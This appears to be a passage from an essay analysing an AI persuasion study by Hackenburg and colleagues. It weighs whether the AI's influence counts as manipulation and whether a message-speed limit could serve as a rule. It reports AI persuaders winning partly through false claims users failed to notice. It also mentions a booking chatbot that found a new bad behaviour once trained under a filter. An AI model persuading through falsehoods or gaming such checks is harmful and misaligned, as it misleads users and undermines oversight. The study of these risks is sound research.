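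Nobody in these experiments applied a definition of manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade people, and measured persuasion as the change in people's own ratings. A change of 13.9 points shows what an AI can do with that instruction, but not whether the influence was undue. In the surgery example, the true and false success rates moved the patient equally far.

The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to the number of checkable factual claims it made, which makes the question harder. When the AI was limited to human typing speed and messages of human length, it made about 12 such claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. A list of permitted explanations would allow an AI to give its listeners many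 relevant facts, and if those facts are accurate and balanced, many people would call this education.

Some of the claims were false, however. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Counting only the accurate claims predicted the persuasive effect less well (75% of the variation), which suggests that false claims also helped to persuade. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with a feeling of having learned a lot.

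This is a problem for any rule that relies on the user to recognise manipulation during the conversation. A user who tells an AI to stop whenever something seems manipulative will rarely do so when the AI is making false claims. Checking the claims separately would help, and can be done without taking a view on which policy is better. But it would not catch an AI that had the same effect using true but one-sided facts.

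Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less time to think of objections. If so, part of the influence might count as manipulation under definitions that require bypassing a person's reasoning. They note that opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, but the AI kept 14% of its original effect while the human persuaders kept 5%. Because so little of either effect remained, this is only weak evidence that people had weighed what the AI told them.

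The speed limit is a possible rough rule. Anyone, whatever their values, can check the length and timing of messages, and the limit removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. But it still left an effect of nearly ten points, and it would slow down an honest tutor as much as a propagandist. The researchers also imposed it on an AI that had not been trained to persuade within it. The booking chatbot behaved badly in a new way only after training with the filter in place, so a fair test of the speed limit would first train an AI to be as persuasive as possible under it. People who had not taken part in the conversations could then read them and judge which methods were acceptable.
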